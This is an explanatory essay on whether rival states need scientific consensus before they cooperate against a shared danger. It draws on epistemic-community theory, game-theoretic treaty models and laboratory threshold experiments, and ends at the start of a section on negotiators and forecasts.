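# Is scientific consensus a precondition for cooperation between rival states?

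## The claim that rivals must first agree on the danger

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on whether a danger exists, what causes it and how large it is. Many accounts of international cooperation treat such agreement as a precondition, meaning that rival states must share an expert assessment of a danger before they will act on it together. People have applied this idea to the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

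Two facts fit poorly with the claim that rivals must first agree on the danger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons while it was expanding its own secret programme. Climate scientists have agreed for decades that human emissions are warming the planet, yet states have cooperated only weakly to cut them.

Neither fact settles whether rivals must first agree on the danger. A treaty that one side secretly breaks is a questionable example of cooperation, and weak climate policy is consistent with the view that consensus is necessary but not sufficient. The answer depends largely on how the claim is defined and how much a treaty must change states' behavior to count as cooperation.

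### Haas's theory of expert influence

The usual source for the idea is the political scientist Peter Haas. In his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how leaders work out their country's interests when they do not understand the problem they face.

Haas's account begins with uncertainty. A government faces a technical problem whose consequences it can only partly estimate, and its success depends on what other governments do. Haas's examples include how to avoid nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the invisible ozone layer. Leaders do not always notice how little they understand, and often only a crisis makes them question their habits. They then also cannot tell which policy will win allies or keep them in power, so they ask specialists.

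The specialists then interpret the problem by explaining what causes what, who stands to gain or lose from a given policy, and how one issue connects to others. They also rule out some options. A government that accepts this picture may redefine its interests or discover new ones, and may also influence other governments, so that policies converge. As the experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Haas thought that such cooperation could outlast the balance of power under which it began.

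He called such a group of experts an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share

1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it;
3. tests of what counts as valid knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will benefit.

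The definition excludes economists as a whole, who are a profession but lack the shared values, though Keynesian economists might qualify. It also excludes lobbies, whose members may share values but have no common causal beliefs. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of a lobby, would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs.

Under this definition, an epistemic community also differs from a scientific consensus. Haas noted that the communities are small in practice, that they need not include natural scientists, and that the knowledge they supply need not be true. A few dozen well-placed people who shared a view could qualify even if the rest of their discipline was divided over it.

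Haas came closest to calling consensus a precondition when he remarked that before states can deal with a problem collectively, "they must reach some consensus about the nature and scope of the problem". The consensus he meant is among states, and he mentioned scientists only as people who might help states reach it.

Haas qualified that sentence heavily. He wrote that governments can learn from new knowledge and still not coordinate. Negotiations over international commodity arrangements collapsed after a consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Different states have reacted differently to the same expert evidence, and earlier studies had not explained how anyone persuades a recalcitrant state to accept findings that conflict with its idea of its own interests. Expert networks influence the form of policies, Haas wrote, but how far states follow them remains "strongly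 conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". Where the experts themselves split into factions, politics has tended to decide the outcome.

Haas's account leaves a further gap for rivals, because he expressly excluded guesses about other states' intentions from the information that leaders seek from experts. That omission may be harmless between friendly governments, but intentions are often the whole difficulty between enemies. Two governments can agree exactly on what a warhead does to a city while neither knows whether the other will keep its word.

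### What later scholars changed

Another political scientist, Mai'a Davis Cross, collected objections to the theory in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013). Ronald Krebs had argued that experts may well guide governments on technical matters, such as the effects of pollution, but that leaders seldom consult them about the basic questions of international politics. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop held that experts get their way by bargaining and building coalitions, like anyone else. If they are right, the theory is seriously weakened, because an expert group's success would be little evidence of the power of knowledge.

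Cross kept the theory but loosened its conditions. She argued that epistemic communities vary in strength and that the strong ones are cohesive, with members who have gone through similar selection and training, meet often, and share professional norms and a common culture. In her view, uncertainty is permanent in world politics, so experts are always at work, not only after a crisis, and more uncertainty does not reliably bring them more influence. They may also work inside the government they advise. Most important for this question, their expertise need not be scientific. Cross counted some groups of diplomats, generals and religious leaders as epistemic communities, and pointed out that the American arms controllers Emanuel Adler studied had based their advice on hypothetical nuclear wars.

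These revisions probably make the theory a better description of how advice works, but they also make the precondition claim much harder to test. If a group of like-minded ambassadors counts as an epistemic community, one can find expert agreement behind almost any treaty, and the claim that rivals need experts who agree weakens to something like the claim that they need negotiators who get along.

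Cross gives one clear example of the older, scientific version of the claim. For years researchers disagreed about whether cholera came from a microbe or from foul vapours. They settled the question in the late 1890s, and governments were then able to enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time. This sequence suggests that scientific consensus helped, but it doesn't show that governments would never have agreed on any rules without it.

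### Whose agreement?

Much of the confusion comes from treating scientific consensus, which is agreement among experts, as the same thing as a shared threat assessment, which is agreement between governments that something endangers them both. A shared threat assessment may or may not rest on science.

Governments can share a fear of some danger without scientific agreement about it, and the reverse is also possible. Two governments may both dread a nuclear war while their experts disagree about how one would start, what it would do to the survivors and which weapons make it more likely. Scientists may also agree without governments acting as if they do. Cross observed that even climate change, which she considered objectively certain, can be perceived as uncertain.

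The distinction matters because a defender of the precondition claim can switch from one meaning to the other. If rivals signed a treaty while scientists were still arguing, the defender can reply that the two governments obviously agreed about *something*. That is a far weaker claim, close to the truism that people do not negotiate over problems they think are imaginary. It may also be false, since one state might sign a ban because it fears a weapon, while its rival signs because it thinks the ban will bind only the other side.

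### Required, enough, or merely helpful

The claim that consensus matters can mean three things, and the same evidence can refute one of them without affecting another.

The strongest version of the claim is that rivals cannot cooperate against a danger without scientific consensus about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives a simple example of such a requirement: without water and oxygen there would be no human life. A single case of the outcome without the condition refutes a claim of this form. One pair of rivals that really cooperated against a danger while their experts were divided would therefore show that consensus is not required, however many treaties followed a consensus.

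A different claim is that consensus is enough, so that rivals cooperate whenever experts agree. A case in which experts agree and rivals still do little would refute it. Hardly anyone defends this claim explicitly, but it seems to underlie the hope that one more scientific report will persuade the holdouts.

Single cases cannot refute the weaker claim that consensus makes cooperation more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that rivals cooperated on six of ten dangers where experts agreed and on two of ten where they did not. The latter two cases would show that consensus is not required, but the difference in rates is what we would expect if consensus makes cooperation more likely. Refuting the weaker claim would require comparing rates across many dangers, including those that never led to a treaty, and finding no difference. Even a clear difference would not establish that consensus caused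 the cooperation, since a problem that is cheap to fix might attract both scientific agreement and treaties.

A single counterexample refutes the strong claim only if it is sound. The states must have been rivals, the experts must have been divided at the time and not just in a historian's retelling, and the cooperation must have been real. It is easy to be wrong about any of these, and one such error can overturn an argument that rests on a single case. Political scientists have a technique for testing necessary and sufficient conditions across sets of cases. *Qualitative comparative analysis* argues that scholars who use it rarely consider that errors in their data might affect their conclusions.

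### How much a treaty has to change

Of those conditions, real cooperation is the hardest to identify. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated the difficulty with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces.

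States choose which treaties to sign, and a government that expects trouble keeping a demanding promise will make an easy one. Downs and his co-authors therefore proposed looking at the depth of cooperation, meaning how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise have done. They suggested estimating what states would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe, from the position on the day of signing or from the trend in the years before, and admitted that both estimates are crude.

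Deeper agreements need stronger threats to enforce them, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In one model, two states would each have tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. A cut of 5 percent needs only the threat of two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain in this example is about 37 percent, and it requires the threat of ending cooperation for good.

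Both sides in that model know exactly what tariffs do, so the limits on their cooperation don't come from disagreement about the facts. Even rivals who agree perfectly about a danger may therefore get no further than a shallow treaty if neither can punish the other for cheating.

It helps to ask separately whether the rivals signed the treaty, whether they complied, whether it changed what they did, and whether the problem got any smaller. The answers can differ greatly, as the legal scholar Kal Raustiala showed in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). He described whaling agreements that for most of their history set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take. Official figures showed nearly perfect compliance, but the rules changed almost nothing. By contrast, most drivers break speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would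 without them. After the Soviet Union fell, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped running.

Raustiala preferred to judge a rule by whether it changed behaviour in the intended direction, because too many other things affect the underlying problem. This standard also makes sense for agreements between rivals. The biological weapons ban was, on paper, as demanding as a treaty can be, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

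Sorted by whether experts agreed and whether the rivals changed their behaviour, the main cases fall roughly like this:

| | Behaviour changed | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts broadly agreed** | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Climate change |
| **Experts divided** | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963); Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972); Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987); Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | Talks on a complete nuclear test ban (1958–1963); Biological Weapons Convention (1972); US–Chinese agreements on AI (since 2024) |

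Some of these placements are debatable. Few experts doubted that germs can kill, so the biological convention could move up a row if the dispute was only over the weapons' military value. The AI agreements are too recent to judge firmly.

If cooperation requires scientific consensus, the lower left cell, for cooperation without consensus, should be empty. It holds four treaties. Defending the strong claim that consensus is required would mean showing, for each treaty, either that the experts did agree or that the treaty changed very little. The upper right cell, for consensus without cooperation, should be empty if consensus is enough to produce cooperation.

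The second route has some promise, because famous arms agreements have turned out to be shallow before. Downs and colleagues pointed out that SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet accord on long-range nuclear weapons, left room for the number of those weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. But they applied the same test to the Montreal Protocol, the leading example of cooperation led by science, and judged it shallow too, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it. A standard strict enough to remove every case from the lower left cell may well remove every case from the upper left one too.

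## Formal models of agreement, disagreement and uncertainty

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether two governments that disagree about a danger can each expect to gain from the same treaty. If they can, self-interest alone does not make consensus a precondition for cooperation. This result would be harder to dispute than a historical case of cooperation without consensus, because it rests on arithmetic. Unless a named author supplied them, the numbers that follow are illustrations, and none is an estimate of a real danger.

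### Rivals who disagree and sign anyway

Suppose two rival states fear a disaster that would cost each of them 100. A pact to reduce the risk would cost each of them 3, and an outside power can enforce it, so neither has to worry about cheating. State A's experts think the pact would cut the probability of disaster by 4 percentage points, while State B's experts think it would cut it by 30. The pact's expected benefit is therefore 4 to A and 30 to B. Both benefits exceed the cost, so both states sign, although one estimate is more than seven times the other and at least one must be wrong.

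If the cost is 10, A refuses because it values the benefit at only 4. The disagreement is the same size as before, but now it blocks the pact.

A state signs an agreement when the reduction it expects in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, exceeds the cost of signing. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 3, each government must expect a reduction of more than 3 percentage points, but how far its estimate exceeds 3 makes no difference. The governments can also have different theories of the danger, since A might fear an accident and B a surprise attack. Signing therefore requires much less agreement than the shared causal beliefs that Haas thought experts supply.

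This example has a limit as evidence against the precondition claim. The more a pact requires states to sacrifice, the less they can disagree and still sign it. Pacts that change a state's behaviour a great deal often require large sacrifices, so the treaties that rivals sign without consensus may tend to be those that change behaviour little. The link is loose, though, because a government may lose little by giving up a whole class of weapons if its generals never wanted them.

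The pact may survive even at a cost of 10. B expects a net gain of 20, so it could offer A a concession worth 8 on another issue. A would then gain 2 and B would still gain 12.

Disagreement about whether a pact helps at all is more serious than disagreement about how much. If A's experts think the pact would make disaster more likely, A will not sign, however low the cost, unless B pays it to. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reviewed relevant older work. Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett had compared ten models of the world economy and found that governments coordinating their policies using the wrong model can end up worse off than with no agreement. Richard Cooper, after studying a century of agreements on public health, concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs are positive and the benefits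 uncertain. His conclusion is close to the claim that consensus is a precondition, but it describes a tendency, and the example of A and B shows that cooperation can still occur.

Consensus can also prevent a pact. If both sets of experts agreed that the pact would reduce risk by only 2 points, neither state would give up 3 for it.

### States that agree and abstain anyway

The pact between A and B depended on an enforcer. Take the enforcer away and agreement on the facts may achieve nothing.

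Suppose ten states agree on all the payoffs from restraint. Each state that shows restraint gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten show restraint, each receives 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. But if one state abstains while the other nine show restraint, it receives 9 and gives up nothing. A state that shows restraint alone receives 1 and gives up 3, for a net loss of 2. Whatever the others do, a state is 2 better off abstaining, so all ten abstain and get nothing.

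This is a prisoners' dilemma like the one over tariffs, but with ten states instead of two, and each is tempted to free ride.

Economists have asked whether some of the states could still form a treaty among themselves. In the usual model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Kolstad gives the stable number of members in such games as the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it brings to one state. Here that ratio is 3, so four states join. Each member receives a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1, while each of the six outsiders gains 4 at no cost. If a member left, the remaining three would only break even, and the model assumes that they would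 then give up restraint, so the state that left would lose its gain of 1. A fifth member could leave without ending the treaty, and its gain would rise from 2 to 4.

The ten states gain 28 in total, out of a possible 70. Kolstad calls the general result depressing. The stable coalition is small when each state benefits a lot from restraint relative to its cost. A large coalition can form when each benefits little, but it then has little to gain.

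### Known and unknown thresholds

In the ten-state example, every act of restraint brings the same small benefit. Some dangers may instead cause little harm up to a threshold and disaster beyond it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asked whether fear of crossing such a threshold could substitute for an enforcer.

Suppose ten states must together supply 100 units of restraint. A state loses 1 for each unit it supplies, and every state loses 20 if the total falls short. Once they have supplied 99 units, any state would gain by supplying the last one, because it would lose 1 instead of 20. Even supplying a full share of 10 units is better than losing 20. So each state wants to supply its share if it expects the others to supply theirs. If it expects them to supply nothing, it also supplies nothing, because its 10 units would be wasted.

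This is a coordination game with a good outcome and a bad one, each of which is stable once everyone expects it. A treaty can work very well here because it only has to get the states to expect the good outcome.

Barrett showed how such a treaty could deter states from leaving. In the example, six players have €40 each. Unless they give a total of €120, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever it has left. Under the treaty, each gives €20 and keeps €20. If one player withdraws, the other five do best to cut their joint contribution to €84. The player that withdrew then has to give the missing €36 itself, which leaves it with €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept by staying in.

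Uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, each extra unit of restraint lowers the probability of disaster by one in a hundred. This is worth 0.2 to the state that supplies the unit but costs it 1, so no state will supply it. Yet the unit is also worth 0.2 to each of the other nine states, or 2 in total, which is twice its cost. The ten would do best to supply all 150 units, each bearing a cost of 15 to avoid a loss of 20. Acting separately, they supply none, and the disaster is certain.

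Within the range, one unit is worth 20 divided by the width of the range, and it is worth buying only if that value is at least 1. So behaviour should switch when the range is 20 units wide.

| Width of the range, in units | Worth of one unit to the state that pays for it | What a state does if it expects the others to do their share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (threshold known) | 20, for the unit that prevents disaster | Supplies its share |
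| 10 | 2 | Supplies its share |
| 20 | 1 | Is indifferent |
| 100 | 0.2 | Supplies nothing |

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, proved a more general version. The dividing line is the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of a unit, which is its cost minus any side benefit to whoever pays for it. With a loss of 15, a cost of 1 and a side benefit of 0.05, the dividing line is a width of 15.8, and student volunteers behaved very differently on either side of it.

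In these models the states agree about everything, including that the threshold lies between 50 and 150 and that every point in the range is equally likely. This is a scientific consensus by any ordinary standard, but cooperation still collapses because the range the experts agree on is too wide. The states need a more precise estimate of the threshold, which the claim that consensus is a precondition does not address.

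Not all uncertainty harms cooperation. If the disaster could cost each state either 10 or 30 with equal probability, the average is still 20, and the calculations don't change as long as governments care only about averages. Barrett likewise found in the full model that uncertainty about the disaster's severity has no effect on cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it is critical. Experts on two sides could therefore disagree for years about how bad a catastrophe would be without weakening the case for a treaty, as long as they agreed fairly closely on the threshold.

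A little uncertainty about where a disaster threshold lies can make coordination much harder. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries face a threshold at 600 units. If they know this, they can coordinate to avoid it when disaster would mean a loss of at least 421 for each country. If they know only that it lies between 590 and 610, the loss has to reach 8,703 before coordination will eliminate the risk, though 565 is enough for them to reduce it. The uncertainty would make little difference to a single government acting for all 20, which would eliminate the risk once the potential loss per country reached 50 in the first case and 55 in the second.

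Those figures also show that countries may fail to cooperate even when they all know exactly where the threshold is. If disaster would cost each country between 50 and 421, the group ought to avoid it, but no single country finds it worth paying its share of the cost of prevention.

Barrett joked that a Doomsday Machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem, but seriously advised looking for strategies that do not depend on thresholds. Barrett's example was the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions turned what would ordinarily be a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. If that is right, treaty designers can sometimes create the incentives that scientists cannot supply.

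### The veil of uncertainty

Other theorists argue that uncertainty can make agreement easier. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed this idea in the 1980s to explain how people come to accept constitutional rules. Someone who can't tell how a rule will affect them has reason to favour one that would be tolerable wherever they ended up. The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of international bargaining in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), and in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) he distinguished this "veil of uncertainty" from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind Rawls's veil do not know their own place in society, whereas people behind the veil of uncertainty know who they are but can't easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

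Suppose a pact would bring one of two states a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 4, and neither knows which it will be. At even odds, each expects to gain 3, so both are willing to sign. But if a study correctly identifies the winner before they sign, and both governments accept the finding, the state that would lose refuses to sign and the pact fails.

In the formal model in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998), countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them than afterwards, and coalitions form more easily among similar countries. Na and Shin concluded that early negotiations are more likely to succeed, and that better scientific information may make society worse off.

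In a later paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo analysed the model and extended it beyond three countries. In the three-country version, a unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Each country's cost is half the square of the amount it cuts. Before anyone learns which country is which, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three joined a pact, each would cut 6 units and expect a net gain of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18. The model assumes that countries join when they are indifferent, so all three join and the total gain is 54.

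If the countries learn their benefits before deciding whether to join, the country with a benefit of 1 stays out, because it would gain nothing from the full pact and 10.5 from staying out. A pact between the other two also fails, because the country with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 inside it and 10 if everyone acted alone. Each country therefore acts alone, and the total gain falls to 29.

So knowledge makes these countries lose almost half of what they could have had. But the full pact held only because of the assumption about indifferent countries, which is weak support for a large conclusion. Carsten Helm's two-country model, which Kolstad describes, is closer to the case of two rivals. Uncertainty helped there too. The countries cooperated while they looked identical and stopped once each knew its own type.

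### When learning helps

Na and Shin assumed that countries know the total benefit of cutting pollution and are unsure only how it will be divided. Finus and Pintassilgo assumed the opposite, that every country will benefit equally but nobody knows by how much. In their model, learning did not shrink the treaty, which had three members either way, and the countries gained more because they could match their effort to the size of the problem.

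Payments between countries can offset much of the harm in the original case. In the two-state example, the winner could pay the loser 5 and both would still be better off. Finus and Pintassilgo found that, with well-designed payments, learning no longer made the treaty smaller, and with nine or more countries it made the treaty larger. Learning raised total gains only when there were ten or more countries.

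Uncertainty that all states share about the size of a problem can still have odd effects on treaty membership. In Kolstad's model, states decide whether to join, then learn how serious the problem is, then decide whether to act. In an example with ten states, one state's restraint brings each state a benefit equal to 40 percent of the cost of that restraint if the problem is serious, and 16 percent if it is mild. If the two cases are equally likely, four states join when they will never learn which is true, and three join when they will. If the problem has only a 10 percent chance of being serious, six join without learning, while with learning the treaty settles at either three or seven members.

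In this model, members that will learn the truth can avoid spending money on a mild problem, which makes membership cheaper. But if the problem turns out to be serious, outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without contributing, so staying out becomes more attractive as a serious problem becomes more likely. Finus and Pintassilgo count Kolstad's later paper on the subject, *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007), among those that confirmed Na and Shin's pessimism about learning.

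Other models give different results. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's game to any number of countries and found that it made little difference whether they negotiated before or after learning. Andre, Finus and Sayin (2017), in *Endogenous Learning to Reduce Uncertainty in Climate Change*, found that when countries cooperate on cutting emissions, sharing research leads to larger stable agreements. The results suggest that learning tends to hurt cooperation when it reveals winners and losers who cannot compensate each other, and tends to help when it reveals a benefit they all share. Beyond that, the effect depends heavily on how the modeller sets up the game.

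### Where the models fail for armed rivals

These models were designed for environmental treaties, and two armed rivals differ from the countries in them in several ways. One is that there are only two of them, which makes cooperation easier. In Barrett's model, two or three countries can sustain full cooperation even without a threshold, because none of them can leave without the others reducing their own efforts. But that works only if the others can see a country leave. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their promises, on the legal principle that treaties are binding. The model therefore doesn't cover a state that stays in the treaty and breaks it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the biological weapons ban.

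Suppose two rivals agree that when either state shows restraint, that state loses 3 and both states gain 2. If both are honest and show restraint, each has a net gain of 1. If one cheats and the other doesn't notice, the cheater gains 2 and the honest state loses 1. If the honest state detects the cheating in time, it stops as well, and both get nothing. Cheating is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of detection is below one half. Above one half, honesty is better for a state that expects its rival to be honest, and the prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination game.

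The temptation to cheat is usually greater with weapons, because a secret arsenal may bring a military advantage as well as saving the cost of restraint. If that advantage is worth another 3, successful cheating brings 5, and the probability of detection has to exceed 80 percent to deter it. Agreement that the weapons are dangerous does not raise that probability, but inspectors, satellites or the difficulty of hiding the weapon might.

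The veil of uncertainty is also thinner between rivals, because they keep secrets from each other, whereas Finus and Pintassilgo assume that all countries are equally informed. A rival's enthusiasm for a treaty can therefore be a good reason to distrust the treaty. In the earlier example, one state gains 10 from a pact and the other loses 4. If one government has privately learned which state will gain, it will sign only if it is the winner. Its willingness to sign is then evidence that the other state will lose, so the other state should refuse.

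Even when both sides are equally ignorant, the pact appeals to them only if each cares about its own gains. A government that counts its rival's gains as equal losses to itself would see an even chance of being 14 ahead or 14 behind, so it would have no reason to sign.

The models also fix membership before the uncertainty is resolved, whereas a real state may be able to withdraw from a treaty after learning that it has lost. A common answer is to make the treaty temporary. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this on a random sample of agreements from the four main areas of international relations, and found that states use fixed terms more often when they are less certain of what an agreement will bring them. An expiry date protects a government against a bad bargain, but it also leaves its rival less time to punish it for cheating.

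## Laboratory experiments on uncertain danger

The models in the previous section predict that players who agree about every fact will still fail to cooperate if they don't know precisely enough where a threshold lies. Economists and psychologists have tested this on volunteers, mostly students, who play for cash. In the standard game, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund, usually over several rounds. Everyone keeps what they have left if the fund reaches a target, but stands to lose most or all of it if the fund falls short.

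Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of their experiment, gives the original rules. As in Barrett's example, six players had €40 each and together needed to collect €120. Each player paid in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

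Most groups missed the target, but in two of the versions players had little financial reason to reach it. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10 percent and €20 when it is 50 percent. The target is clearly worth reaching only when the risk is 90 percent and the average falls to €4, yet only about half the groups in that version reached it. The rest failed even though every player knew the exact target and odds. However, players had no formal way to announce their intentions. In later experiments, groups that could do so were usually much better at reaching a known target.

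### The size of the loss and the place of the threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg varied what players knew about the size of the loss and about the threshold for avoiding it. When players knew the threshold, most groups avoided disaster, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold.

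Barrett and Dannenberg's games lasted a single round, so players could not watch what others did and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put the chance of avoiding disaster in these games at 85 percent when the threshold was known, and at about zero when it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units.

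A range of 100 to 200 is very wide, so in 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ones on 500 students in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, each player proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them.

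| Possible thresholds, in chips | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The model had put the dividing line at a range 15.8 chips wide, and behaviour changed between 10 and 20.

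The groups that faced a range of 140 to 160 gave up a large gain for small individual savings. If each player had bought 16 chips, the group would have been safe and each would have gone home with €32, only €0.50 less than in a group that just met a known threshold of 150. If nobody bought any chips, each would go home with €16. But once the others were buying their 16, a player who held back one expensive chip saved €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05, and added 5 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, which costs €0.75 on average. This net gain of €0.20 a chip was apparently enough to make cooperation fail. With a range of 145 to 155, the same chip would have been worth €1.50 in reduced risk, so holding it back did not pay.

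Some players still bought chips, although the model predicted that none would. In the widest range, most bought nothing or just the ten cheap chips, and only 2 of the 100 players bought all 20.

Players also used their pledges differently when the threshold was less certain. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with a known or nearly known threshold mostly said they had pledged what they meant to buy. Those facing wider ranges said they had mainly used their proposals and pledges to get other people to buy more. If governments behave similarly, a rival's promises are least informative when the science is vague, which is when you would most like to rely on them.

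### When nobody knows the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players always knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues withheld the odds from some players. In their experiment, 300 students played the ten-round game in groups of six. Each student had €40 and two chances to propose a total for the group. Some groups knew that the target was €120, while for the others it could be any of thirteen amounts from €0 to €240. If a group missed its target, each player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

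In one version every amount was equally likely, and in another the middle amounts were more likely. In two more, neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. For one of these, the experimenters sent a student who didn't know what the balls were for into another room to spread 50 of them over a blank grid, and the resulting pattern set the odds.

All ten groups with a known target reached it, and seven of them paid exactly €120. When the target was uncertain but the odds were known, two of the ten groups in each version paid at least €120. When the odds were unknown, one of the ten groups did so in one version and none did in the other. The difference between two groups and none means little by itself, but contributions were also lower and more erratic when players did not know the odds.

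The average proposal was close to €120 in every version, yet only one of the 40 groups with an uncertain target collected as much as its members had proposed. The first round seems to have mattered a lot. In the version with the student's grid, the group that collected the least paid in €6 in the first round and €26 by the end, while the group that collected the most paid in €14 in the first round and €118 by the end. When asked about fairness, 31 percent of all players said they had cut their payments after seeing others pay little, and only 6 percent said they had paid more after seeing others pay a lot.

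But €120 is a harsh standard for groups that did not know the target. When all thirteen amounts were equally likely, a group did best on average by paying €100 and accepting a 54 percent chance of disaster. On average, the groups in that version paid €101.40 and so cooperated roughly as well as they could have, but the best outcome available to them was worse than when the target was known.

Hurlstone and colleagues got almost the same result in Australia, where six-player groups faced a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. The groups paid $101 on average, close to the best group total of about $107 and far above the $11 or so expected if players had considered only their own earnings. The collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found in single-round games did not happen in these longer ones, despite the wider range of possible thresholds. One plausible reason is that players could see who was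 paying each round and respond, but the games also differed in their stakes and group sizes, so the comparison cannot prove it.

### Warnings that arrive partway through

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world gets closer to it. To test whether that would help, Hurlstone and colleagues unexpectedly told some groups more about the threshold after round five. Some learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

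The vaguer warning had almost no effect. Groups that received it had a 38 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 percent for groups that received no warning. The more precise warning raised the average payment to $124, about what groups paid when they knew the threshold from the start, and raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 61 percent. With only ten groups of each kind, the increase in payments was statistically significant, but the increase in the chance of avoiding disaster was not.

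Even among the groups with the sharper warning, only two of the ten paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe. Most took the strange risk of aiming for about $120, or $20 per player, which left them with an even chance of disaster.

These experiments don't give a general figure for how precise the science must be. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 30 and 10 percent of the threshold. Their sharper warning, which covered 10 percent on either side of the midpoint, helped. But no group succeeded with Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 140 to 160, which was narrower, at about 7 percent on either side. The precision needed depends on how large a sacrifice restraint requires and how bad the disaster would be, and nobody has a good way to translate either from poker chips to carbon emissions or missiles.

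*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people recruited online, tested warnings that disaster was closer than players had thought. Each player in a group of five had 40 tokens. All groups succeeded when they knew from the start that they needed 100 tokens, but only 64 percent did when they knew that they needed 150.

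The players who needed 150 tokens knew the threshold, so factual uncertainty cannot explain any failure to reach it. They were asked to give up 30 of their 40 tokens to keep 10, when a player who gave nothing would still keep 4 after a disaster. Certainty about the threshold helped, since only 28 percent of groups raised 150 tokens when it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, but it did not make giving up 30 tokens attractive.

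Other groups were first told that the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. They contributed far more after the warning, and nearly all of them passed 100 tokens. But only 28 percent reached 150 when the warning gave a range of 135 to 165, and 36 percent when it gave 145 to 155. The rules allowed a group to contribute at most 100 tokens during the last five rounds, so a group that had collected 50 by then could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum every round. This makes the experiment a rather severe test of warnings, but also a fair representation of learning the truth late.

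### What negotiators do with a forecast

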